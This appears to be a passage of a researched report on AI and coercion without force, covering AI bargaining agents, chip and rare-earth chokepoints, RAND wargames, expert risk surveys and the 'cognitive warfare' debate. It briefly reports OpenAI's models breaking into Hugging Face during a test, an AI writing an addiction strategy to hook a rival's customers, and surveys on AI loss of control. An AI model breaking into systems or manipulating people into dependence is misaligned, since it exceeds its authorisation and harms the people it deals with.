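If AI agents do the bargaining for people, firms and governments, those with better agents might gradually take more from everyone else. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested this with nine models that are now old. One agent tried to buy a car, a device or a house as cheaply as possible, and another tried to keep the price high. Compared with deals in which both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, a weaker buyer paid about 2% more, and a weaker seller received 9.5% less on average. Some weak agents also broke their instructions. GPT-3.5 and a small Qwen model often agreed to prices above the buyer's budget.

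In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained without human involvement. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two parallel versions, Anthropic secretly gave some people the small model Haiku 4.5 and others the much stronger Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, compared with an average price of about $20. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

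People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a perfectly fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. This is the most worrying result of the experiment, because people who don't know they are getting worse deals have no reason to change agents. But the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made both models, and they traded things like ping-pong balls.

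A stronger model does not always win, though. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Better models wasted less of the possible gain. The weakest tier accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did. But who got the larger share depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable it was. Alibaba's best Qwen model, although highly capable, was the weakest seller against other companies' models and kept only 27% of the gain. The largest influence was how patient the instructions told each agent to be, which a customer can change for free.

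Agents may also fail to use an advantage. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models bargained over a price after the researchers described one side as strong or weak. Sellers made similar extreme opening offers whichever description they received, and buyers used their advantage inconsistently. A government or company that wants to coerce a customer has to recognise its leverage, so this was a serious limitation, at least in models of that period.

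If a country did all its trade through weaker agents, it might get terms 13% worse, roughly the gap in Project Deal. With imports and exports together equal to 30% of its output, it would lose about 4% of output every year. This would be a heavy burden, but the country would still govern itself. It could end the loss by buying a better agent, but it would be in much more trouble if nobody would sell it one.

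### Hubs that one state controls

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how states use such refusals. They argued that many global networks grow around a few hubs, rather than connecting everyone equally, because newcomers prefer to connect to whoever already has the most connections. A state with legal authority over a hub, and officials able to exercise it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

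Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under European and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, although a ban on its oil had also hurt it. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again. This time Iran enriched more uranium. European governments set up INSTEX, their own channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction because companies feared losing access to the American market.

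AI services produce both effects. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI found propagandists among their customers and banned them. Physical inputs to AI are easier to study because governments have restricted them for longer.

### Advanced chips

The United States used this power against two Chinese telephone equipment makers before it restricted AI chips. In April 2018 it barred American firms from selling parts to ZTE, which had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks. By June it had agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept American compliance monitors. ZTE complied, but the demands were limited, and President Trump wanted a deal with China's president.

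Huawei had more engineers and was much more important to the Chinese state. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Huawei's revenue fell 29% in 2021, but the company survived and did not change its behaviour as Washington wanted. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, and by 2024 its revenue was close to its 2020 peak.

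On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department extended this approach to a whole country by requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The controls were mainly meant to slow China down, so China could not end them by making a concession. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, made slower versions for China that stayed within the limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Washington banned those versions a year after the first controls, and Nvidia designed another. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024.

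The controls did hurt Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. Chinese factories lack ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits and which the Dutch government has never allowed the company to sell to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine. It had not yet produced a working chip, and people close to the project did not expect one until about 2030.

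In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports of the chip Nvidia was selling to China. It allowed sales again in July, and in December it said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. By then China had started to build substitutes and was reluctant to become dependent on American chips again. Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips, partly because they wanted them to use Chinese ones.

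### Rare earths

China also has a chokepoint in rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and computer disk drives. The ores are fairly common, but refining them is dirty and difficult, and China does about 90% of it.

In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands. Traders then reported that shipments of rare earths to Japan had stopped, and Japan released the captain within days. It is uncertain whether the reported halt led to his release, because the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston found no clear fall in Japan's import figures and Japan had other reasons to calm the dispute. Afterwards, Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, and Japanese manufacturers learned to use less of the metals. Over the next decade Japan's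 dependence on Chinese supply fell from roughly 90% to 60%.

The United States took the warning less seriously. Rare earth prices soared after 2010 and then fell sharply, and Molycorp, the company that had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Ten years later the United States still relied on China. On 4 April 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week. Licence applicants also complained that China wanted sensitive details about their products and customers, which looks like an example of the panopticon effect.

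The United States was a very powerful target, yet it made concessions. In the summer, it lifted restrictions on selling chip design software to China as part of a truce. China announced wider controls in October, including rules for goods that other countries made with small amounts of Chinese material. The two presidents met on 30 October and agreed on another truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its export controls to many subsidiaries of Chinese firms. The United States also cut a tariff by ten percentage points. Each country could hurt the other, and neither came close to dictating terms. The United States also began to build a substitute for Chinese supply. The Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the company that now owns the American mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price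 for ten years so that a fall in prices could not ruin it as it had ruined Molycorp.

A smaller dispute showed that the location of factories can matter more than who owns them. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used an old emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which finished most of the company's chips. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers could not replace them quickly, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, and no one had used or threatened force.

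### Models and cloud services

A company can withdraw access to an AI model or to rented cloud computing much faster than a government can stop ships, but customers have also replaced these services quickly. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software connections to its models from China, where it had never officially offered access. Chinese AI companies responded at once with discounts and free help for developers who wanted to switch. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they were based. Neither company was asking for a concession, and the cut-offs probably helped their Chinese competitors find customers.

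Cloud services are harder to leave because they store the customer's records. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi and moved its email to an Indian provider, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. That September, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. *The Guardian* also reported that the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre. Both customers adapted and continued what they were doing.

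After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative because it feared being cut off.

The clearest concession came from Ukraine during its war with Russia. On 3 March 2025 the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, and it soon stopped sharing intelligence too. The satellite company Maxar also closed Ukrainian users' access to an American government image service. On 11 March Ukraine said it would accept a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did, and the United States restored aid and intelligence the same day. The pressure was economic and informational, but it worked so fast because Ukraine could not replace the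 information in time and the Russian army made waiting very dangerous.

A supplier may also be weaker than its customer. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI agreed to supply the department instead. Anthropic went to court. The company controlled an important model, but the government had another supplier and could damage Anthropic's wider business.

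That balance could shift as armed forces come to depend on a few companies. Small Wars Journal's *The Faceless War* (2026) lists the private firms the American military now relies on, including Palantir, which has a ten-year army contract worth up to $10 billion. It warns that a failure at one supplier could damage military planning and defences against propaganda at the same time. Its description of these companies as an informal general staff is less persuasive, because they cannot give orders to soldiers as a general staff can.

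| Target and date | What the supplier withheld | What the target did |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2010 | Rare earths, according to traders | Released the captain, then cut its dependence over a decade |
| ZTE, 2018 | American parts | Complied and paid within two months |
| Huawei, from 2019 | American parts and advanced chips | Lost sales, then found Chinese substitutes |
| China, from 2022 | Advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | Adapted, with substitutes still incomplete |
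| Chinese developers, 2024 | OpenAI's models | Switched to Chinese models |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Arms, intelligence and satellite images | Accepted a ceasefire proposal in about a week |
| United States, 2025 | Rare earths and magnets | Traded concessions and began building substitutes |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft's services | Sued, switched email and regained access |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Some Microsoft storage and AI services | Moved its data |

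### Whether the leverage lasts

Some argue that this kind of leverage weakens with use because its targets learn to escape it. Farrell and Newman themselves expected states to try to bypass hubs that others control. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50%, and that the controls had pushed Chinese firms to develop their own chips. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but the behaviour of Huawei, Japan and the International Criminal Court fits his account.

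Others reply that substitutes take too long to matter. China has been unable to buy ASML's best machines since 2019, and if Chinese machines can replace them by 2030, it will have gone more than a decade without them. Dependence can also return. The United States had 15 years after Japan's experience to develop its own supply of rare earths, and it failed mainly because Chinese metals were cheaper.

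If a cut-off costs the target *L* a month and a substitute takes *m* months to build, holding out costs it about *L* × *m*. The target has reason to give in if it would lose less by conceding. At a loss of $2 billion a month, holding out would cost $2 billion if the target needed one month to replace a chatbot, and $240 billion if it needed ten years to develop a replacement machine. Stockpiles and smuggling reduce the loss, which is why both sides of a trade war buy so much in advance. The demand matters as much as the loss. ZTE could survive what Washington wanted from it, but a country told to give up its independence might accept an enormous loss before conceding. Older sanctions also worked best when their aims were limited.

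AI could change *m* in either direction. A country with good AI systems of its own might design a substitute for a missing part much faster than engineers can today. Without such systems, a country would fall further behind because it would need them to catch up. The argument that one economy could outgrow the rest depends on a gap of this kind lasting for years. So far, the gap in models has been the easiest to close, and anyone can keep using an openly published model even if its maker later objects. *The Faceless War* suggests that falling costs might spread AI to small states and armed groups, but describes control by a few powers as equally plausible.

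The controller of a chokepoint also has to choose between using its leverage and keeping it. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended chip sales to China by saying that America should sell enough for Chinese developers to become addicted to its technology. Claude Fable 5 wrote down the same strategy for its rival's vending machine. The strategy preserves leverage only while the supplier doesn't cut customers off, and customers who read Lutnick's remarks can see the plan. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials cited similar remarks when they steered companies away from Nvidia's chips.

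## Scenario exercises and expert surveys

Fear of losing work to AI is a real grievance that foreign propagandists can exploit. The fake accounts that complained about American data centres tried this, but hardly anyone noticed them. Evidence about a stronger campaign comes from exercises in which people rehearsed a response and from experts' estimates of the danger.

### RAND's Societal Warfare games

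RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) describes seven two-hour games that the American policy research organisation ran between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on security.

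In the scenario, China ran a coordinated information campaign that exploited Americans' anger about lost jobs and fears about AI safety. It then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players discussed how the United States should respond, while notetakers recorded each discussion on a standard template. RAND's researchers then looked for themes that came up in several games.

The games belong to RAND's "Day After AGI" series. Each scenario centres on an acute national or economic security crisis that also marks a step towards a future transformed by AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on another exercise in the series, describes how a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion.

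Players found it hard to work out who was responsible and to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart. They struggled to reach a decision in time for it to help. They thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough against such a fast campaign. State and local officials might face it first, without clear information from federal agencies or a good understanding of the AI systems involved. Allies could have helped identify the culprit and respond, but the mechanisms for doing so were underdeveloped.

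The players also concluded that China's narratives succeeded because the audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, and that the messages did not need to be convincing. This is the most interesting finding about domination through information, but the public in the games was fictional, so nobody measured its distrust or what influenced it. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, cited in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), offers some support. In that survey, 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. However, people can have low expectations of AI without distrusting the government.

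If the players were right, such a campaign would not need the changes in attitude that the persuasion experiments measured. A campaign aimed at people who are already angry only has to get them to act, and a chatbot's effect on attitudes is weak evidence of how many would join a riot.

RAND recommends that the government treat public trust as a national security priority, by retraining workers, teaching people about AI and getting AI companies to make credible safety commitments. Retraining would be useful even if China never ran such a campaign. But a government that regards distrust as a security problem may start to treat its critics as foreign agents. Players in the exercise found it hard to tell protest from foreign influence, and a real government under attack would also have a political reason to blame foreigners.

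### What a game can establish

Games are good at exposing gaps in plans. If several groups of players can't say who would warn a state governor about a foreign campaign, officials can check whether anyone has that job. If nobody does, the gap is real, even if the campaign is unlikely. But the players may simply not know the answer, since a law student may be unaware of a procedure that a serving official uses every week. Some exercises therefore recruit people who hold office. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an exercise on AI-enabled cyber threats that the center ran in July 2026 with members of two committees of the House of Representatives.

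The games can't show how likely the scenario is, because RAND's researchers wrote it so that China launched the campaign and then attacked. Running the scenario seven times showed that different groups had similar trouble with it, but did not test whether such a campaign would work. RAND warns only that campaigns like this "might" lead to violence faster than the United States can respond.

A two-hour session also leaves out anything that develops slowly. *Utopia or Oblivion?*, a futuristic game that Gartenstein-Ross and Urban describe under the same title, ran for more than two weeks in 2021. In a real campaign, platforms would have months to remove accounts and the public might lose interest, but the campaign would also have months to build an audience.

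The scenario included a physical attack on data centres, which limits what it can show about domination without force. Such an attack could count as an armed attack under the UN Charter, which would give the United States the right to defend itself by force. The games therefore tested how an information campaign might help prepare for sabotage or hide it, but not whether the campaign alone could have made the United States give way. The format also favours sudden events. Gradual disempowerment would be hard to stage because it might never cause a crisis for the committee to meet about.

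### What AI researchers worry about

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The first three rounds had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents. The fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 in one of six leading conferences or journals. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

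The survey's respondents rated how much concern various scenarios for the next 30 years deserved. They worried more about damage to public information than about AI with goals of its own.

| Scenario | Share who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
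| Authoritarian rulers control their population | 69–72% |
| Inequality grows | 69–72% |
| Dangerous groups obtain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI system has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

These percentages don't measure how many researchers expect domination without force. The TIME article *Katja Grace* quotes one of the 2023 scenarios as "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population". Rulers could do that with propaganda, surveillance or armed robots, and a respondent who had any of these in mind could choose "extreme concern". In the inequality scenario, AI disproportionately benefits certain individuals, who might become very rich without controlling anyone.

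Concern is also different from probability. A researcher might be extremely concerned about deepfakes because they are certain to spread, while expecting most of the harm to be modest. The threshold for reporting concern also seems low. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts found that at least a third of respondents reported substantial or extreme concern about each of the eleven scenarios.

Concern about existential risk can look common or rare depending on how a survey words the question. Portfolio describes a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. People can rate many dangers as serious when they see a list, but this question made them choose one. A low share on the open question is therefore compatible with a high share on a list, and neither is obviously the better measure of what researchers believe.

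### The chance of extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts also asked researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the 2024 round the average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. With the answers to three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

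The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, but the average rose by only about two points from its 2023 level, which was 16.2% according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next. Researchers also disagreed widely. Among the 1,321 who answered that question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

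Small changes in wording made little difference. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023, three of the four versions of the question had a median answer of 5%, and the fourth had 10%. Larger changes mattered much more. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave the same probability for 2098. Portfolio notes that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap, although the definitions differ.

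For this subject, the main problem is that the question combines two outcomes: everyone dying, and people surviving without power. A researcher who answers 10% might mean 9% for the first and 1% for the second, or the reverse. Someone who expects a massacre can therefore give the same answer as someone who expects a bloodless loss of control. It would help to ask about each outcome separately, and to ask whether the loss of power would require force.

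*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found that models' average estimate of this risk was 10.2%, and that their answers varied about a fifth as much as those of human researchers. Models gave loss of control over AI as the main cause in 88% of answers and almost never chose malicious use. Their agreement adds little evidence because companies train them on much of the same text.

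### A panel that compared 24 risks

The International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research by an international group of experts, has catalogued dangers from biased algorithms to loss of control, but few studies had compared such dangers systematically before 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) presents a comparison by 272 experts, made in a Delphi study in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing each other's ratings and reasons. They estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be by 2030, including the chance of a catastrophe, once assuming that governments and companies would continue their existing practices and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

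| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with existing practices | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities, including persuasion and political strategy | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

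False information was the top worry in the AI Impacts survey but has the lowest chance of catastrophe in this table. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the contrast would make sense if researchers regard deepfakes as a common harm that rarely leads to disaster. Even so, when the Delphi experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, 22.1% disinformation and influence, and 21.6% the loss of a shared picture of reality.

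The 18% chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by 2030 covers much more than domination. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (about a third of 1% of annual US output), or a harm such as the collapse of democracy around the world. The description of the risk also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could count a company that overcharged its customers by $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

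Stricter definitions of catastrophe produce much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, where forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. A definition based on deaths would miss quiet domination, which could happen without killing anyone.

The experts did agree that most of the responsibility for preventing these harms lies with developers of general-purpose AI and with governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is awkward for power centralisation because developers and governments are also the most likely to gain power. One expert similarly argued that power centralisation is unusually persistent because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

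### Who answers

Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, so the averages may not reflect the views of everyone invited. Nobody knows what the other 90% would have said, but if they had given an average of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the average for everyone invited would be about 6%, a third of the published figure. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 round for this kind of bias in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the mix of respondents, but worried and unworried people within each group may still have responded at different rates.

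The 2024 survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. It also took place before OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll of 103 researchers, which the publication Cybernews conducted in October 2026. Most thought the major risks came from how people use AI and from its effects on society. Asked about AI that improves itself, 30.4% considered it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% considered it somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, each of these percentages could easily be off by ten points even if the sample were random.

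Another limitation of the AI Impacts surveys is that most respondents are well placed to judge how persuasive a model might become but have no special knowledge of how soldiers, judges or voters would react to it. Officers and election officials could say more about whether their colleagues would obey a ruler who had won power by deception, and a survey of them could leave the technical forecasts to AI researchers.

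## Is it war? The comparison and its critics

RAND called its exercises "Societal Warfare" games, although the Chinese campaign in them began with messages rather than weapons. Many writers now describe such campaigns as a kind of war. The label influences which department deals with a campaign, how much money that department gets and whether a government feels entitled to answer with force.

### Four phrases

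"Information war" is the oldest of the current phrases. Thomas Rona, an engineer at Boeing, used it in a 1976 report on weapon systems to mean a contest over the signals and data that military equipment depends on. The term now also covers hacking, propaganda and much else. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND tried to separate these meanings in *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993). They used "cyberwar" for attacks on an army's communications and "netwar" for efforts to change what a society believes about itself, but few people kept to the distinction. The Atlantic Council's *Information fires*, which calls for the US military to prepare faster for this kind of conflict, acknowledges that information warfare remains poorly defined.

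"Cognitive warfare" caught on among NATO planners around 2020. It shifts attention from the information itself to the way people perceive, reason and decide.

*Quiet War*, a 2026 blog essay, takes the term "quiet war" from Neal Asher's novels, in which AI systems gradually replace politicians whom nobody respects, and the public is too comfortable to revolt. The essay claims that a similar shift has begun as banks, employers and governments hand decisions to software. It also says that no AI system is attacking anyone and that current systems have no goals of their own, so it describes gradual disempowerment. Asher's own text includes the remark that "even using 'war' seems overly dramatic".

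"AI cold war" refers to the rivalry between the United States and China. Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer popularised the term in a 2018 *Wired* article, *The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All*. The comparison fits in that the two powers compete for allies and technology without fighting each other directly. But the United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded, while goods trade between the United States and China came to more than $500 billion in 2024, which is why each could hurt the other so much over chips and rare earths. The original Cold War is also a poor model of conflict without force, because it included wars in Korea and Vietnam that killed millions of people.

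### Chinese and Russian sources

In 1999 two colonels in the Chinese air force, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, published *Unrestricted Warfare*. They counted as war both the American defeat of Iraq in 1991 and the currency speculation that shook several Asian economies in 1997. They listed two dozen kinds of warfare, including atomic, financial, regulatory and media warfare. They proposed that war, traditionally the use of armed force to make an enemy submit, now meant using every means, armed or unarmed, lethal or not, to make an enemy accept one's interests.

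*Unrestricted Warfare* is an argument by two Chinese colonels that recommends combining other means with armed force, so it is weak evidence that China expects to win without weapons. Western writers often treat the book as a secret plan, partly because a later English edition carried the subtitle "China's Master Plan to Destroy America", which the colonels did not write.

The Chinese military's official doctrine of "three warfares" covers public opinion, psychology and law. In *ＡＩで「認知戦」強化へ 米国防総省が新たな取り組み*, a column in a Japanese newspaper, Gertz (2026) quotes the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, as saying that cognitive operations aim to subdue the enemy without fighting. This is an ambition, expressed in a phrase that goes back to Sun Tzu, some 2,500 years ago.

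The Russian theory of reflexive control is more precise. Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematician and psychologist, developed it in the 1960s. Reflexive control means giving opponents specially prepared information that leads them to choose, of their own accord, the action you want. Lefebvre wrote the situation as *T*, side *x*'s picture of it as *Tx*, and side *y*'s picture of that picture as *Txy*. If *y* knows how *x* reasons, *y* can change *Tx* so that *x*'s own reasoning leads to the choice *y* wants. In a 2004 article, Timothy Thomas, an American analyst of Russian military thought, described how the Soviet Union paraded fake missiles in front of foreign attachés so that Western scientists would waste years trying to match them.

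The false advice in Forethought's coup scenario is an example of reflexive control. The method works only if the side using it understands its target accurately. Russia had studied reflexive control for decades, but in February 2022 it badly misjudged how Ukraine's government and army would react to an invasion.

### NATO's concept

NATO defines cognitive warfare as "the fight for cognitive superiority", carried out through coordinated military and non-military activities, in peace as well as war, to gain, keep and protect a "cognitive advantage". *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report from NATO's Chief Scientist, also gives a definition by the alliance's research organisation, in which the goal is to exploit features of human thinking to disrupt, influence or change decisions. An election campaign would meet this second definition.

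The report concedes that the practice is old, but argues that technology now lets adversaries target large parts of the population as well as the armed forces. False information can disrupt a commander's decisions at any step, from observing events and making sense of them to deciding and acting. Military decisions are also exposed because governments need civilians to support them. The report concludes that soldiers cannot handle the problem alone, and recommends research on weakening opponents' abilities, improving human and machine thinking, and recovering from attacks. NATO's scientists had started 20 projects on the subject by April 2025. The report carries a disclaimer that it is not NATO's official position, and it does not estimate how many decisions such campaigns have changed.

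Krewson (2025), who designed NATO's concept, makes the best-developed case in *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon*. In August 2013, a year after President Obama had called chemical weapons a "red line", a chemical attack killed civilians in Ghouta, near Damascus. Russian media and diplomats spread doubts about who was responsible, and the United States accepted a Russian-brokered deal instead of bombing Syria. Krewson calls this a victory through paralysed decision-making. Russia's campaign may have contributed to the decision, but the British Parliament had voted against joining the strikes, and many Americans opposed another war after Iraq. In return for not bombing, the United States also got Syria's commitment to give up its chemical weapons.

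Another of her examples depends on violence. Between 2019 and 2021, insurgents in northern Mozambique used online rumours and faked footage to frighten people out of towns before attacking them. The rumours worked because the insurgents did kill people. By 2020 more than 400,000 people had fled.

### The definition Congress asked for

The US Senate Armed Services Committee complained in 2025 that the Pentagon lacked "strategic clarity" on cognitive warfare, HSToday's *Pentagon Lags Behind China in Realizing Strategies for Cognitive Warfare* reports. According to committee language quoted by Station HYPO, a naval history site, officials kept confusing information warfare, cyberwarfare, cognitive warfare and influence operations. The committee asked for a definition of cognitive warfare by 31 March 2026 and an account of how the term related to existing doctrine. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's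 *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?*, by the army officer Cole Livieratos, says that the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act included this request.

The deadline passed without a public definition, and there was still none in September, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026). The Pentagon may have answered Congress privately, since many reports to congressional committees are never published. Gertz reports that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office is nevertheless starting a cognitive warfare programme, which it expects to produce new tools within three to five years. The tools would detect hostile material, generate text, video and audio in reply, and measure whether the replies worked. In Congress, Cammack's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed requiring the Pentagon to write a strategy against foreign influence in the "cognitive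 domain", another term without an agreed meaning.

### An old practice under a new name

Armstrong (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test*, uses the history of the early Cold War to criticise the term "cognitive warfare". He was responding to the defence analyst Frank Hoffman's definition, which is based on tailored messages and non-violent methods that bring an advantage "in the cognitive domain" or some other desired outcome. Armstrong objects that the "or" treats a means as an end, because nobody wants an advantage in what people perceive for its own sake. He thinks the definition also puts too little emphasis on alliances, aid and trade, which often matter more than messages.

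Armstrong prefers the term political warfare. The American diplomat George Kennan defined it in 1948 as a nation's use of all the means at its command, short of war, to achieve its objectives. In 1954, decades before anyone proposed AI as a means of domination, the strategists Robert Strausz-Hupé and Stefan Possony described the ultimate success of political warfare as one government making another's decisions without military occupation.

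Armstrong thinks the new label also gives the job of countering influence campaigns to the wrong people, the armed forces. They usually act only once a crisis has become military, and by then a campaign may have succeeded. He calls relying on them a "Maginot mentality", a phrase he borrows from Henry Kissinger that refers to the French fortifications the German army went around in 1940.

But his alternative has some of the same faults. It still contains the word "warfare", and he defines it to cover almost any hostile use of power short of open combat. A 1962 book that he cites with approval counted sabotage and terrorism as political warfare, so the older term doesn't separate conflict without force from conflict with force either.

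Defenders mostly accept that the practice is old and say that technology has changed it. Krewson points to how quickly attackers can now reach people in daily life. Giordano (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, lists what AI adds, including dividing a population into small groups, adjusting a story as people react and inventing experts. The Cipher Brief's *The Cognitive Battlefield is Now Decisive Terrain* stresses that small acts can add up. It gives the example of a false report of measles in Ukraine, sent by text message, which is trivial alone but could matter as one of hundreds.

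*Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* argues that cognitive warfare is more precise than propaganda because personal data lets an attacker send each person a different message. But personal data barely made the chatbots in the British policy experiments more persuasive, although stolen medical records or private messages might help more.

### Whether anyone could test it

*Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), a defence of NATO's concept of cognitive warfare, gives the example of a commander who bombs a bridge to stop supplies. The bombing may also frighten the population, but the fear is a by-product. If the commander bombs the same bridge mainly to convince people that their government can't protect them, the bombing becomes part of cognitive warfare. Whether an event counts therefore depends on the attacker's main aim, which outsiders rarely know. Because bombing can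 be part of cognitive warfare, a victory in cognitive warfare could also be due entirely to explosives.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative doubts that anyone can measure success. Some analysts propose recording how long an enemy commander takes to decide, or how many errors the commander makes. An observer would still have to separate the effect of the messages from fatigue, bad organisation and everything else in a battle, and guess what the commander would have done without them. Livieratos recommends accepting that nobody will ever know precisely. That may be sensible for a general who has to plan with what is available, but it is not enough to support a claim that such methods could decide a large conflict without weapons.

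*Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* admits that the evidence for influence operations is thin. It says the case must rest on making hostile campaigns more costly and harder to run, a modest aim that can be checked.

### Subversion and specific emotions

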